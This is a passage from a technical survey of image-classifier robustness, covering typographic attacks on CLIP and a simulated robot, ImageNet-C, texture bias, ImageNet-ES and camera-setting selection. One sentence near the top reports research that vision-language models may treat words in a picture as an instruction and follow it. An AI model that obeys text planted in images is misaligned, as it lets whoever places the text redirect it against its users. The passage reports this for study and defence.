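GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that have replaced them. Research from 2026 suggests the problem persists in at least some newer systems. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that changing the vision networks of several large vision-language models substantially improved their answers to questions about pictures with misleading text. *QuISE* (2026) describes a further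 risk, that such models may treat words in a picture as an instruction and follow it.

### A robot that picks up the sticker

Iranmanesh and Liu tested what happens when a robot acts on a wrong label in a simulated home, where it has to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The robot's standard recognition software, DETIC, does not respond to written words, so the team added CLIP to imitate other robots that depend on it. CLIP compared a cropped picture of each detected object with the name of the requested object, and any picture with a similarity above 0.28 was treated as showing the target. They then put a printed sticker with the target's name in plain view, closer to the robot's starting point than the real target.

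Without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. The team tested the stickers on these 59 tasks so that they could blame new errors on the sticker. With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of them (68%). In the other 19, the sticker never reached the threshold, which the team attributes to the viewing angle or to objects in the way.

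In 37 of the 40 cases, the "wrong object" was the sticker itself. In the other three, the robot picked up a knife because the sticker was visible behind it in the cropped picture. The experiment therefore mainly shows that CLIP can mistake a written name for the thing named. Only the three knife cases show a word changing the label of another object. The experiment also had no blank stickers for comparison.

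The robot stored each label in a map of the home and did not check it again, so an early error could determine what it fetched several seconds later. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest running the classifier again just before the robot grasps the object. That would catch an error caused by one poor view, but in these trials the sticker was still visible then, so CLIP might well have produced the same label.

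### Switching off the reading

A different remedy is to make CLIP worse at reading. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network that pass written words on to the final vector. A vision transformer combines its patches through many small components called attention heads, each of which weights some patches more than others. The team added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's weight fell on that strip. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, gave the strip far more weight than the other heads did.

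Their method, Dyslexify, ranks the heads by this measure and works down the list, switching off each head whose removal improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. It stops before ordinary accuracy falls by a full percentage point, or earlier if too many heads in a row bring no gain. In the smallest of the five models tested, it switched off 8 of 144 heads. Accuracy on three collections of real notes rose by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and the collection. Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-label subset of ImageNet, changed by less than 0.7 points. The largest loss of ordinary accuracy was 1.7 points, for one model classifying types of aircraft.

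The altered models still labelled only 62 to 73% of the pictures correctly in the largest of the three collections. They also became 8 to 30 points worse at recognising printed words, so the method is unsuitable for models that have to read packaging or street signs.

Hufe and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using a program to find text in a picture and then blurring it. On ImageNet-100 pictures with added words, blurring gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify for all five models, and it changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than about 0.3 points. The program has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify alters the model once. Blurring looks like the better choice for someone who only wants fewer errors and can handle the extra computation.

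Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, describe a newer method that suppresses a reading head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. This is meant to leave ordinary pictures unaffected, and they report almost no loss of accuracy on them. Even their simpler version, which suppresses the chosen heads on every picture, lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about 1%, while raising accuracy under misleading words by up to 46.9%.

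### Whether a note is a natural perturbation

The notes in SCAM carry words chosen to contradict the objects and mislead the models, so they are not natural perturbations in the strict sense. But the team didn't need a computer to find the words, and didn't try out positions until one worked. The same kind of picture can easily occur by accident, for example when someone keeps screws in an old honey jar without removing the label, or sticks a note reading "milk" on the fridge as a reminder. A person still sees a jar of screws and a fridge, so the correct classification stays the same.

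Most writing on everyday objects matches the object, and the word "honey" on a jar of honey makes a model more likely to classify it correctly. In SCAM, the word always contradicts the object, so the 26-point loss is the average when the word is wrong. The average loss in daily use must be much smaller.

Dyslexify gives indirect evidence of how much incidental writing affects a classifier. Hufe and colleagues found that some ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures contain watermarks or copyright notices, and that these activate the attention head that responds most strongly to text. But switching off the heads that respond to text hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet-100, so the writing in its pictures can't help or harm accuracy much overall. That may not hold in a kitchen or a shop, where most packages have print on them and people reuse the containers.

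## ImageNet-C, a test with fifteen simulated corruptions

A researcher who tests a classifier on only one kind of change, such as a sticker or a note, can pick one that the classifier happens to handle well. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C so that everyone would test on the same wide range of changes. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to every validation picture in ImageNet. Orhan and Lake (2019), in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, put the total at 3.75 million pictures (15 × 5 × 50,000).

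The corruptions form four groups. The noise group has three kinds of random speckle: Gaussian noise, which appears in poor light; shot noise, which occurs because light consists of separate particles; and impulse noise, which can come from errors in the stored data. The blur group imitates missed focus, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards the object. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital group contains low contrast, local stretching of the image, coarse pixels and strong JPEG compression.

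### How the program makes fog, snow, frost and brightness

The recipes are short. YAMLE, a software library, includes a copy of the original code adapted to different picture sizes. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, and the formula for fog is

$$x'=\frac{M\,(x+a\,m)}{M+a}$$

Here $x$ is a pixel's old value, $x'$ is its new value, and $M$ is the highest value in the photograph. The density of an artificial cloud at that pixel is $m$, which ranges from 0 to 1. The strength $a$ rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. If $M$ is 1, the result is 40% photograph and 60% cloud at severity 1, and 25% photograph and 75% cloud at severity 5. Where $m$ is 0.5, a dark pixel of 0.1 and a bright one of 0.9 become 0.40 and 0.60 at severity 5, so their difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2.

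The diamond-square algorithm generates the fog pattern. It starts with widely spaced points and sets each point in between to the average of its neighbours plus a random amount. It then repeats this at smaller distances, reducing the random amounts each time. At high severities the random amounts shrink more slowly, which makes the fog patchier.

For snow, the program draws a random number for every pixel, enlarges the pattern so that specks grow into flakes, removes the faint ones and smears the rest into streaks. It makes the photograph paler, then adds the streaks and a copy of them rotated by 180 degrees. For frost, it cuts a random piece out of a picture of frost and adds it to the photograph. At severity 1, the frost is at 40% strength and the photograph at full strength; at severity 5, the frost is at 75% and the photograph at 60%.

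The brightness corruption raises every pixel's brightness by 0.1 at severity 1 and by 0.5 at severity 5, capping the result at the maximum of 1. At severity 5, white letters on a light grey background vanish because both reach that maximum. None of the 15 corruptions simply darkens a picture, so ImageNet-C doesn't simulate a dark room.

### The rule against training on the test

A network could score well by training on the same 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) prohibited training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their paper. In the 2019 version, they discourage it and ask researchers to state whether they did it. Both versions supply four more corruptions, one for each group, for researchers to use while developing a method: speckle noise,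 Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and a change in colour saturation.

The rule exists because the test is meant to measure how well a network copes with changes that were not in its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people cope easily with unfamiliar changes, like a new Instagram filter. But leaving only the tested corruption out of training may not be enough, because some of the 15 resemble each other. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks for the small CIFAR-10 pictures on all corruptions but one and tested them on the missing one. When impulse noise was left out, accuracy on it still rose from 54% to 90%, but the networks had trained on shot noise and speckle noise, which look much the same.

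### From error rates to one score

The score compares a classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of pictures that classifier $f$ labels wrongly under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

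$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

Papers usually multiply both by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and a lower score is better. Without the division, corruptions that cause many errors in every network would dominate the average. But the division also gives some errors more weight than others. AlexNet made fewer errors under brightness than under impulse noise, so lowering a network's error rate by one percentage point under brightness improves its mCE 1.6 times as much as the same reduction under impulse noise.

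The table shows the calculation for ResNet-50, which mislabels 23.9% of clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich published AlexNet's error rates and both kinds of Corruption Error. Multiplying AlexNet's error rate by the Corruption Error gives ResNet-50's error rate.

| Corruption | AlexNet, % wrong | ResNet-50, Corruption Error | ResNet-50, % wrong | ResNet-50, relative Corruption Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
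| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 | 62 |
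| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 | 89 |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6 | 85 | 55 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 | 132 |
| Average | 78.9 | 76.7 | 61 | 105.0 |

A score of 57 for brightness means that ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet. AlexNet was wrong on 56.5% of the brightened pictures, so ResNet-50 was wrong on about 32% of them. The same calculation gives ResNet-50 an error rate of 54% for fog (0.66 × 81.9) and 74% for glass blur (0.89 × 82.6). Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 mislabelled about 61% of the pictures, two and a half times its error rate on clean ones.

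### More accurate, but no more robust

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures too, so a lower mCE doesn't prove that it copes better with the corruptions themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much each network's error rate rises above its clean error rate:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

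The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. The corruptions raised ResNet-50's error rate by about 37 percentage points on average, from 24% to 61%, and AlexNet's by about 35 points, from 43.5% to 79%. VGG-19, which came out between the two, scores 123. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, although accuracy had improved greatly.

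Relative Corruption Error is somewhat unfair to accurate networks, because their error rates have more room to rise. If a corruption destroyed pictures so completely that every network got them all wrong, AlexNet's error rate would rise by 56.5 points and ResNet-50's by 76.1, giving ResNet-50 a relative Corruption Error of 135. This may explain part of the result for noise, where AlexNet was wrong about nine times in ten, but it cannot explain the result for JPEG compression. Both networks were far from total failure there, yet AlexNet's error rate rose by 17 points and ResNet-50's by about 23.

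Some newer designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-50, which combines more parallel calculations in each layer, had a clean error rate of 22.9%, almost the same as ResNet-50's, but an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. A larger version, ResNeXt-101, reached 62.2 and 80.1. So accuracy and robustness did not always improve together among the networks Hendrycks and Dietterich tested.

ImageNet-P measures perturbation robustness by turning each validation picture into sequences of more than 30 slightly different frames. Its flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the classifier's answer changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean picture instead.

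### Reliance on texture

Corruption scores measure how often a network fails but not why. One explanation is that classifiers rely on an object's surface more than people do. Snow and noise disturb the look of a cat's fur more than the cat's outline, so a classifier that relies on fur should make more mistakes than a person.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with a program that gives one picture the surface texture of another. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant". The team made 1,280 such pictures, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks had recognised separately. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories.

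Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, so the researchers compared only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these answers, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

The team then made a version of ImageNet that replaced the texture of every picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave the shape answer 81% of the time. Training on both painted and ordinary pictures lowered the network's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, with large improvements for 13 of the 15 corruptions. None of the corruptions had been in the training data. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%.

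The experiment shows that ResNet-50's preference for texture comes from its training pictures rather than its design. It is weaker evidence that texture causes the errors under corruption, because the painted pictures also differ from photographs in colour and fine detail, and their greater variety alone might have helped. AlexNet also doesn't fit a simple link between shape and robustness. Its answers matched the shape 42.9% of the time, almost twice as often as ResNet-50's, but it made more errors under every corruption.

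### Reliance on fine detail

A related explanation concerns fine detail in both textures and edges. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves of brightness. Broad waves carry gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and narrow waves carry hairs, grain and sharp edges.

Yin and colleagues removed most of the waves from ImageNet pictures and trained networks on what was left. With only the broad waves, a network labelled more than 30% of the pictures correctly, although they looked like blobs of colour. With only the narrow waves, it labelled more than 50% correctly, although people could see almost nothing in the pictures. Fine detail is therefore quite useful for predicting the label, and ordinary training does not discourage a network from using it.

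Gaussian noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. Natural pictures contain relatively little fine detail, so the noise obscures that detail first. Many kinds of blur also damage mainly fine detail, whereas fog and low contrast mainly affect the broad changes. If this explanation is right, a network that learns to rely less on fine detail should do better under noise and blur but worse in fog.

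Yin and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to a ResNet-50's training pictures. They also trained networks that received filtered pictures. The table gives the accuracy for each corruption in per cent, averaged over its five severities.

| Training | Clean pictures | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 44.9 | 41.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
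| With added noise | 74.3 | 69.6 | 52.2 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| Fine detail filtered out | 70.8 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 40.3 | 34.7 |
| Broadest waves filtered out | 75.0 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 64.6 | 49.1 |

All the results went in the expected direction. Noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by about 25 points but lowered it in fog by 10. Filtering out the broadest waves lowered accuracy under noise and raised it in fog. A carmaker that tested its network only on noisy pictures would have judged the noise training a success and put a car on the road with a network that was less accurate in fog.

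Hendrycks and Dietterich had found something similar when they used a program to remove noise from the pictures before classification. ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the program also smoothed away fine detail in pictures without noise, causing more errors there than it prevented in the noisy ones.

The width of the waves doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues created random noise whose waves had the same strengths as those of simulated fog and added it to the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy in the densest fog from 74% to 46%, although it should have helped if only these strengths mattered. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad shading, because broad shading carries most of the information in natural pictures. The experiment would need repeating on larger pictures, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found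 in a 2018 paper that corruption tests on pictures as small as CIFAR-10's did not predict robustness on larger ones.

### Stored averages that no longer fit

A network can also fail because it scales the new pictures wrongly inside. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, use batch normalisation. At many points in the network, the program subtracts an average from each signal $z$ and divides by a measure of spread:

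$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, the program calculates the average $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ from the current group of pictures. It also stores running values of both, which it normally uses after training.

Suppose a filter that responds to edges has a stored average of 10 and a spread of 2. On a clear day, a strong edge produces a signal of 12, which becomes +1. Fog makes all the edges fainter, so the filter's signals average 4 with a spread of 1, and the same edge produces 5. With the stored values, that 5 becomes −2.5, which the later layers treat as an unusually weak edge. With values calculated from the foggy pictures, it becomes +1 again.

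Schneider and colleagues tested this explanation in 2020 by replacing the stored values with ones calculated from the corrupted pictures, without using labels or retraining the network. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2, about twice the improvement that Geirhos and colleagues achieved with painted pictures. The corrupted pictures evidently still contained much of the information the network needed, but the stored values kept the network from using it.

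A program generally needs several pictures with the same corruption to calculate new averages. A car driving through steady fog can collect them within seconds, but a car that has just left a tunnel has no pictures of the new light yet. A website also lacks a matching set if it receives one foggy photograph, then a blurred one, then a clear one.

Batch normalisation can also help. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, VGG-19 had an mCE of 88.9 without it and 81.6 with it. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (Altındiş, Dalva and colleagues, 2021) compared it with group normalisation in networks that outline every object in a scene. Group normalisation calculates averages separately for each picture and stores none. It made the networks more robust to corruptions, as the explanation predicts, but batch normalisation worked better on clean pictures from other collections.

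Vision transformers also usually calculate their averages from the picture itself, so they have no stored values to replace. Researchers have developed many other ways to adjust a network while it is in use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of such methods, includes ImageNet-C among the standard tests.

### Fog that ignores distance

The formula for simulated fog contains no distance. A hand in front of the lens and a mountain on the horizon lose the same share of their contrast wherever the artificial cloud is equally dense. In real fog, light from an object fades with every metre it travels, and scattered light takes its place. The usual approximation for fog of even density is

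$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

where $J$ is the object's brightness without fog, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. With a density of 0.014 per metre, 87% of the light from a sign 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 25% of the light from a sign at 100 metres. ImageNet-C's densest fog keeps about 25% of everything, as if the whole scene were 100 metres away.

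ImageNet-C's simulated fog doesn't account for distance, so a classifier might fail the test because fog obscures a nearby object that real fog would hardly affect. It might also pass without facing a typical difficulty of real fog, where the foreground is clear but the object behind it has almost disappeared. The same criticism applies to motion blur, because a moving camera blurs near objects more than distant ones.

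Kar and colleagues responded in 2022 with 3D Common Corruptions, a set of simulated corruptions that account for the layout of the scene. Its ImageNet version has 12 corruptions, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which uses it alongside ImageNet-C. ImageNet photographs don't record distance, so a program has to estimate it from the picture, and any mistake in the estimate puts fog in the wrong place. The set addresses the objection about distance, but its corruptions are still added to existing photographs.

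ImageNet-C applies its main corruptions one at a time. To test them together, Altındiş and colleagues applied four corruptions, one from each group, to the same picture. At severity 3, which they considered realistic for a single corruption, the combined pictures were unrecognisable, so they used severity 1.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's comparison are now old, and ResNet-50's 76.7 is mainly a baseline for newer methods, such as training on randomly altered pictures. Researchers still use ImageNet-C, but recent papers run it in so many ways that their results don't form a single ranking.

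*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5. *SwordBench* (2026) omits severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object, so the label may no longer be correct. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 corruptions, apparently the standard 15 plus the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for development. *Suppress and Diversify* uses a smaller version of ImageNet with 100 labels.

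*CORE-STACK+* (2026), a method for combining several networks, achieved a mean corruption error (mCE) 4.2 points lower than deep ensembles, a standard way to combine separately trained networks. This result is hard to compare with scores on the original test because it covers 19 corruptions instead of fifteen, and the difference alone doesn't give the method's own mCE.

*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy instead of mCE. CLIP labelled 25.7% of the corrupted pictures correctly on average, with 13.0% under Gaussian noise and 55.0% under brightness. A method that adjusts CLIP during use raised the average only to 26.3%, the best result of the three methods compared. ResNet-50's errors in the original test correspond to an average accuracy of about 39%, but CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures, and the two averages may cover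 different severities. Neither the 26.3% nor the result for *CORE-STACK+* is the best ImageNet-C score of 2025 or 2026.

The file format can also affect a score. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage. Yin and colleagues avoided this damage by applying 12 of the corruptions in memory during testing. Their ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 50.9% of the pictures correctly, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich's published error rates imply about 40% for the same 12 corruptions. This gap of about 11 points is larger than the gain from many new methods, although separate training runs for the two networks may account for part of it.

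Comparing models' ImageNet-C scores is meaningful only if the scores use the same picture files, the same 15 corruptions and all five severities, and divide each model's errors by AlexNet's. The comparison must also include what each model was trained on, because a model trained on billions of web pictures may already have seen many with similar damage.

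## ImageNet-ES, photographs taken under controlled light and exposure

Brightening a finished photograph, as ImageNet-C does, poorly imitates taking one with camera settings that don't suit the light. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) instead photographed the same pictures repeatedly in a dark room, varying the light and the camera settings. They called the collection ImageNet-ES, for environment and sensor.

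### Three ways to brighten a photograph

Three camera settings control how bright a photograph turns out. The shutter speed is the time during which light reaches the sensor. The aperture is the opening in the lens, written as an f-number that rises as the opening gets narrower. ISO sets how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal. Until the sensor reaches its maximum, the brightness $B$ of a photograph follows

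$$B\propto\frac{L\,t\,S}{N^2}$$

where $L$ is the light coming from the scene, $t$ the shutter time, $S$ the ISO and $N$ the f-number. Doubling the time or the ISO doubles the brightness, and doubling the f-number cuts it to a quarter.

Each setting has a side effect. A long shutter time blurs anything that moves, a high ISO makes the photograph grainy, and a wide aperture leaves only a narrow range of distances in focus. At 1/60 second and ISO 2,000, a passing cyclist may come out blurred. Changing to 1/480 second and ISO 16,000 keeps the brightness the same and makes the cyclist sharper, but adds grain. *Artificial Tripartite Intelligence* (2026), a design for robot vision, enforces a minimum shutter time in the dark, on the grounds that moderate blur is often less harmful to models than a signal that is too weak.

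Most cameras have automatic exposure, which chooses the settings to give a brightness that looks right to people. It can compensate for large changes in light. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), the light at a robot's front camera fell by a factor of 10.7, but the average brightness of its pictures fell by a factor of only 1.03.

### What editing cannot restore

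A sensor can't record brightness above a maximum value. On a scale from 0 to 255, it records both sides of a fold in a white shirt as 255 if their true brightnesses are 300 and 400. Darkening the file afterwards turns both sides the same grey, so it doesn't recover the fold.

Dark photographs are noisy because photons (particles of light) arrive at random. A pixel that should receive $n$ photons on average typically receives about $\sqrt{n}$ more or fewer. With 10,000 photons the error is about 100, or 1%. With four photons it is about two, or 50%, so a pixel on a dark grey sleeve and one on a black coat may well record the same value. Brightening the file multiplies the signal and the error equally. Software can smooth the noise or fill in likely detail, but the result is a guess at what the sensor didn't record.

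### A television in a dark room

Baek and colleagues set up a camera, a large television and two ceiling lamps in a completely dark room 1.5 metres square and 2 metres high. They picked 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten for each of 200 labels, and showed them on the television one at a time. The camera photographed each picture with the lamps on and again with the lamps off.

In each light it took five photographs of each picture with automatic exposure, which gave 20,000 photographs. It also photographed half of the pictures (the validation part) with 64 combinations of manual settings and the other half (the test part) with 27. That added 128,000 and 54,000 photographs, for a total of 202,000.

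The 27 combinations use ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000, shutter times of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 second, and apertures of f/5, f/9 and f/16. By the formula above, the brightest combination is about 164,000 times as bright as the darkest, so some photographs were bound to come out almost black or white. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some photographs lost essential features. An average over all 27 combinations therefore includes photographs that no person could label either.

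Because nothing in the room moved and the screen was flat, a long shutter time caused no motion blur and a wide aperture left little out of focus. The collection tests brightness and noise well, but it leaves out most of the trade-offs that arise when a camera is in a moving car.

### Accuracy by model and setting

The table gives the accuracy in per cent for some of the models that Baek and colleagues tested. EfficientNet-B0 is a small convolutional network, SwinV2-B is a vision transformer, and OpenCLIP-h is a large CLIP-style model. DINOv2-g, the largest, learned from 142 million unlabelled pictures. The "best" setting is the manual one that gave the highest accuracy on the test photographs, so the team could identify it only afterwards, using the correct labels.

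| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

For ResNet-50, a random manual setting would have been 18 points better on average than automatic exposure. Only OpenCLIP-h and the two DINOv2 models did better with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting outperformed OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, which has about 120 times as many parameters. Baek and colleagues conclude that researchers may have put too much effort into models and too little into the pictures given to them. The comparison favours EfficientNet-B0,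 though, because only its setting was chosen with hindsight. At its best setting, OpenCLIP-h did as well as it did on the original pictures.

Some photographs taken at the settings that worked best for the models were so pale that a person would struggle to make out the object, and some taken at the worst settings looked clear. The team judged this from examples and reports no test with human viewers.

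Automatic exposure kept accuracy fairly steady when the lamps went on or off. Across the four models compared, accuracy differed by 2.4 to 4.4 points between the two lighting conditions. With a fixed manual setting, the difference reached 18.2 points in the worst case.

A network may also pick up clues from the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) hid the central 95% of each photograph and trained a simple classifier to name the camera's maker from a network's output. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type model they tried, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine makers. It could also predict ISO, aperture and exposure better than chance. If most training photographs of owls were taken at high ISO, grain would become a clue for "owl", and that clue would be misleading in a grainy photograph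 of a cat.

### Training on real changes of light

Baek and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 in several ways to find out whether training helps. Basic alterations to the training pictures changed colours and reduced the number of brightness levels, while stronger ones came from the AugMix and DeepAugment methods. For some versions, the team replaced half of the training pictures with photographs from the validation part of ImageNet-ES, leaving out those too distorted to recognise. All versions also used ordinary cropping and flipping. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the same 200 labels.

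| Added to the training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic alterations | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Basic and strong alterations | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet-ES photographs, basic and strong alterations | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training with the strong alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by more than six points but did not improve it under real changes of exposure. Training with the real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by about six points and on ImageNet-C slightly. But these photographs were taken in the same room and with the same camera as the test images, so part of the gain may not carry over to other settings.

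The result for the strong alterations also counts less against them than it appears to, because the retraining used only 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, 11 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues list a larger training collection for that network, which may explain some of the difference.

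### Detectors that misjudge the dark

Because a classifier picks a label for any image, engineers sometimes add a detector that scores how familiar each image is and rejects those with low scores. The simplest, MSP, uses the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer. Newer ones such as ViM also use signals from inside the network. Their designers mostly meant them to catch images of things the classifier has no label for, such as a close-up of a fabric when the labels cover only animals and tools.

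With EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier, the detectors that Baek and colleagues examined clearly separated ordinary pictures from close-ups of textures, but their scores for the ImageNet-ES photographs were spread over the whole range between the two groups. Some of this spread is appropriate, since some of the photographs are easy to recognize and others are nearly impossible. The team therefore asked whether a detector accepts the photographs that the classifier labels correctly and rejects the rest.

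Five detectors were compared under 54 conditions (27 settings, each with the lamps on and off). The scores of the older MSP and ODIN rose with accuracy, as they should. The link was weaker for the newer ReAct, ASH and ViM. As accuracy approached zero, ViM's familiarity scores rose sharply, so it accepted many photographs that the classifier had labelled wrongly. Yet ViM did best of the five on collections of objects outside the classifier's list of labels. An engineer who chose ViM for that result could get no warning of the classifier's errors when the lights fail.

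### Printed pictures and six kinds of light

A television produces its own light, so switching on a lamp changes its picture much less than it changes the look of a shoe or a dog. Baek and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and suggested using printed photographs or real objects. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC and fixed them to a board 28 centimetres from the camera. They lit the prints with two lamps in six combinations of brightness and direction, leaving out the condition with both lamps off because the photographs came out black. The lamps lit the prints rather than the scenes in them, so the set does not reproduce the glare of low sun on a road.

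The new collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs, 30,000 of them taken with automatic exposure. Averaged over 12 model versions, accuracy with automatic exposure fell from 59.8% with the television to 34.2% with printed pictures, while the average over the manual settings fell further, from 65.6% to 21.4%. Automatic exposure therefore did better on average than a random manual setting with printed pictures, but worse with the television.

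### Letting the model choose

In the same paper, Baek and colleagues introduced Lens, a method that chooses camera settings for a particular model and scene. The camera photographs the scene with each of several settings $p$. The classifier processes every photograph $x_p$, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\;\max_{k}\;P(k\mid x_p)$$

Here $P(k\mid x_p)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $k$. Suppose the classifier labels a dark photograph of a teapot "bucket" with probability 0.35, a pale one "teapot" with probability 0.80, and a grainy one "teapot" with probability 0.55. Lens keeps the pale photograph and outputs "teapot". The method doesn't need correct labels or change the network.

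With all 27 settings to choose from, Lens raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 32.1% with automatic exposure to 78.6% on the television pictures, and from 17.6% to 43.3% on the printed ones. It also outperformed automatic exposure for each of the other models. Lens worked much less well when it chose settings by a detector's familiarity score instead of confidence. For ResNet-18 on the television pictures, accuracy was 73.8% with confidence, 53.4% with ViM's score and 47.2% with ASH's.

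Schneider and colleagues' method of recalculating a network's stored averages had worked well on ImageNet-C but helped little here. On photographs taken with automatic exposure, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the television pictures from 39.2% to 34.2% and raised it on the printed ones from 13.1% to only 20.0%.

Taking 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, according to the paper, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres in that time. If Lens uses only the 18 settings with the shortest shutter times, the time drops to 0.16 seconds. This hardly changed ResNet-18's accuracy with the television (73.7%), but its accuracy on the printed pictures fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, probably because they are darker and need the long shutter time. Both times match the sum of the shutter times alone, but a real camera also needs time to change its settings.

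Lens rates photographs by the classifier's confidence, which can be high even when the classifier is wrong. In that case, Lens picks the photograph that misleads the classifier most.

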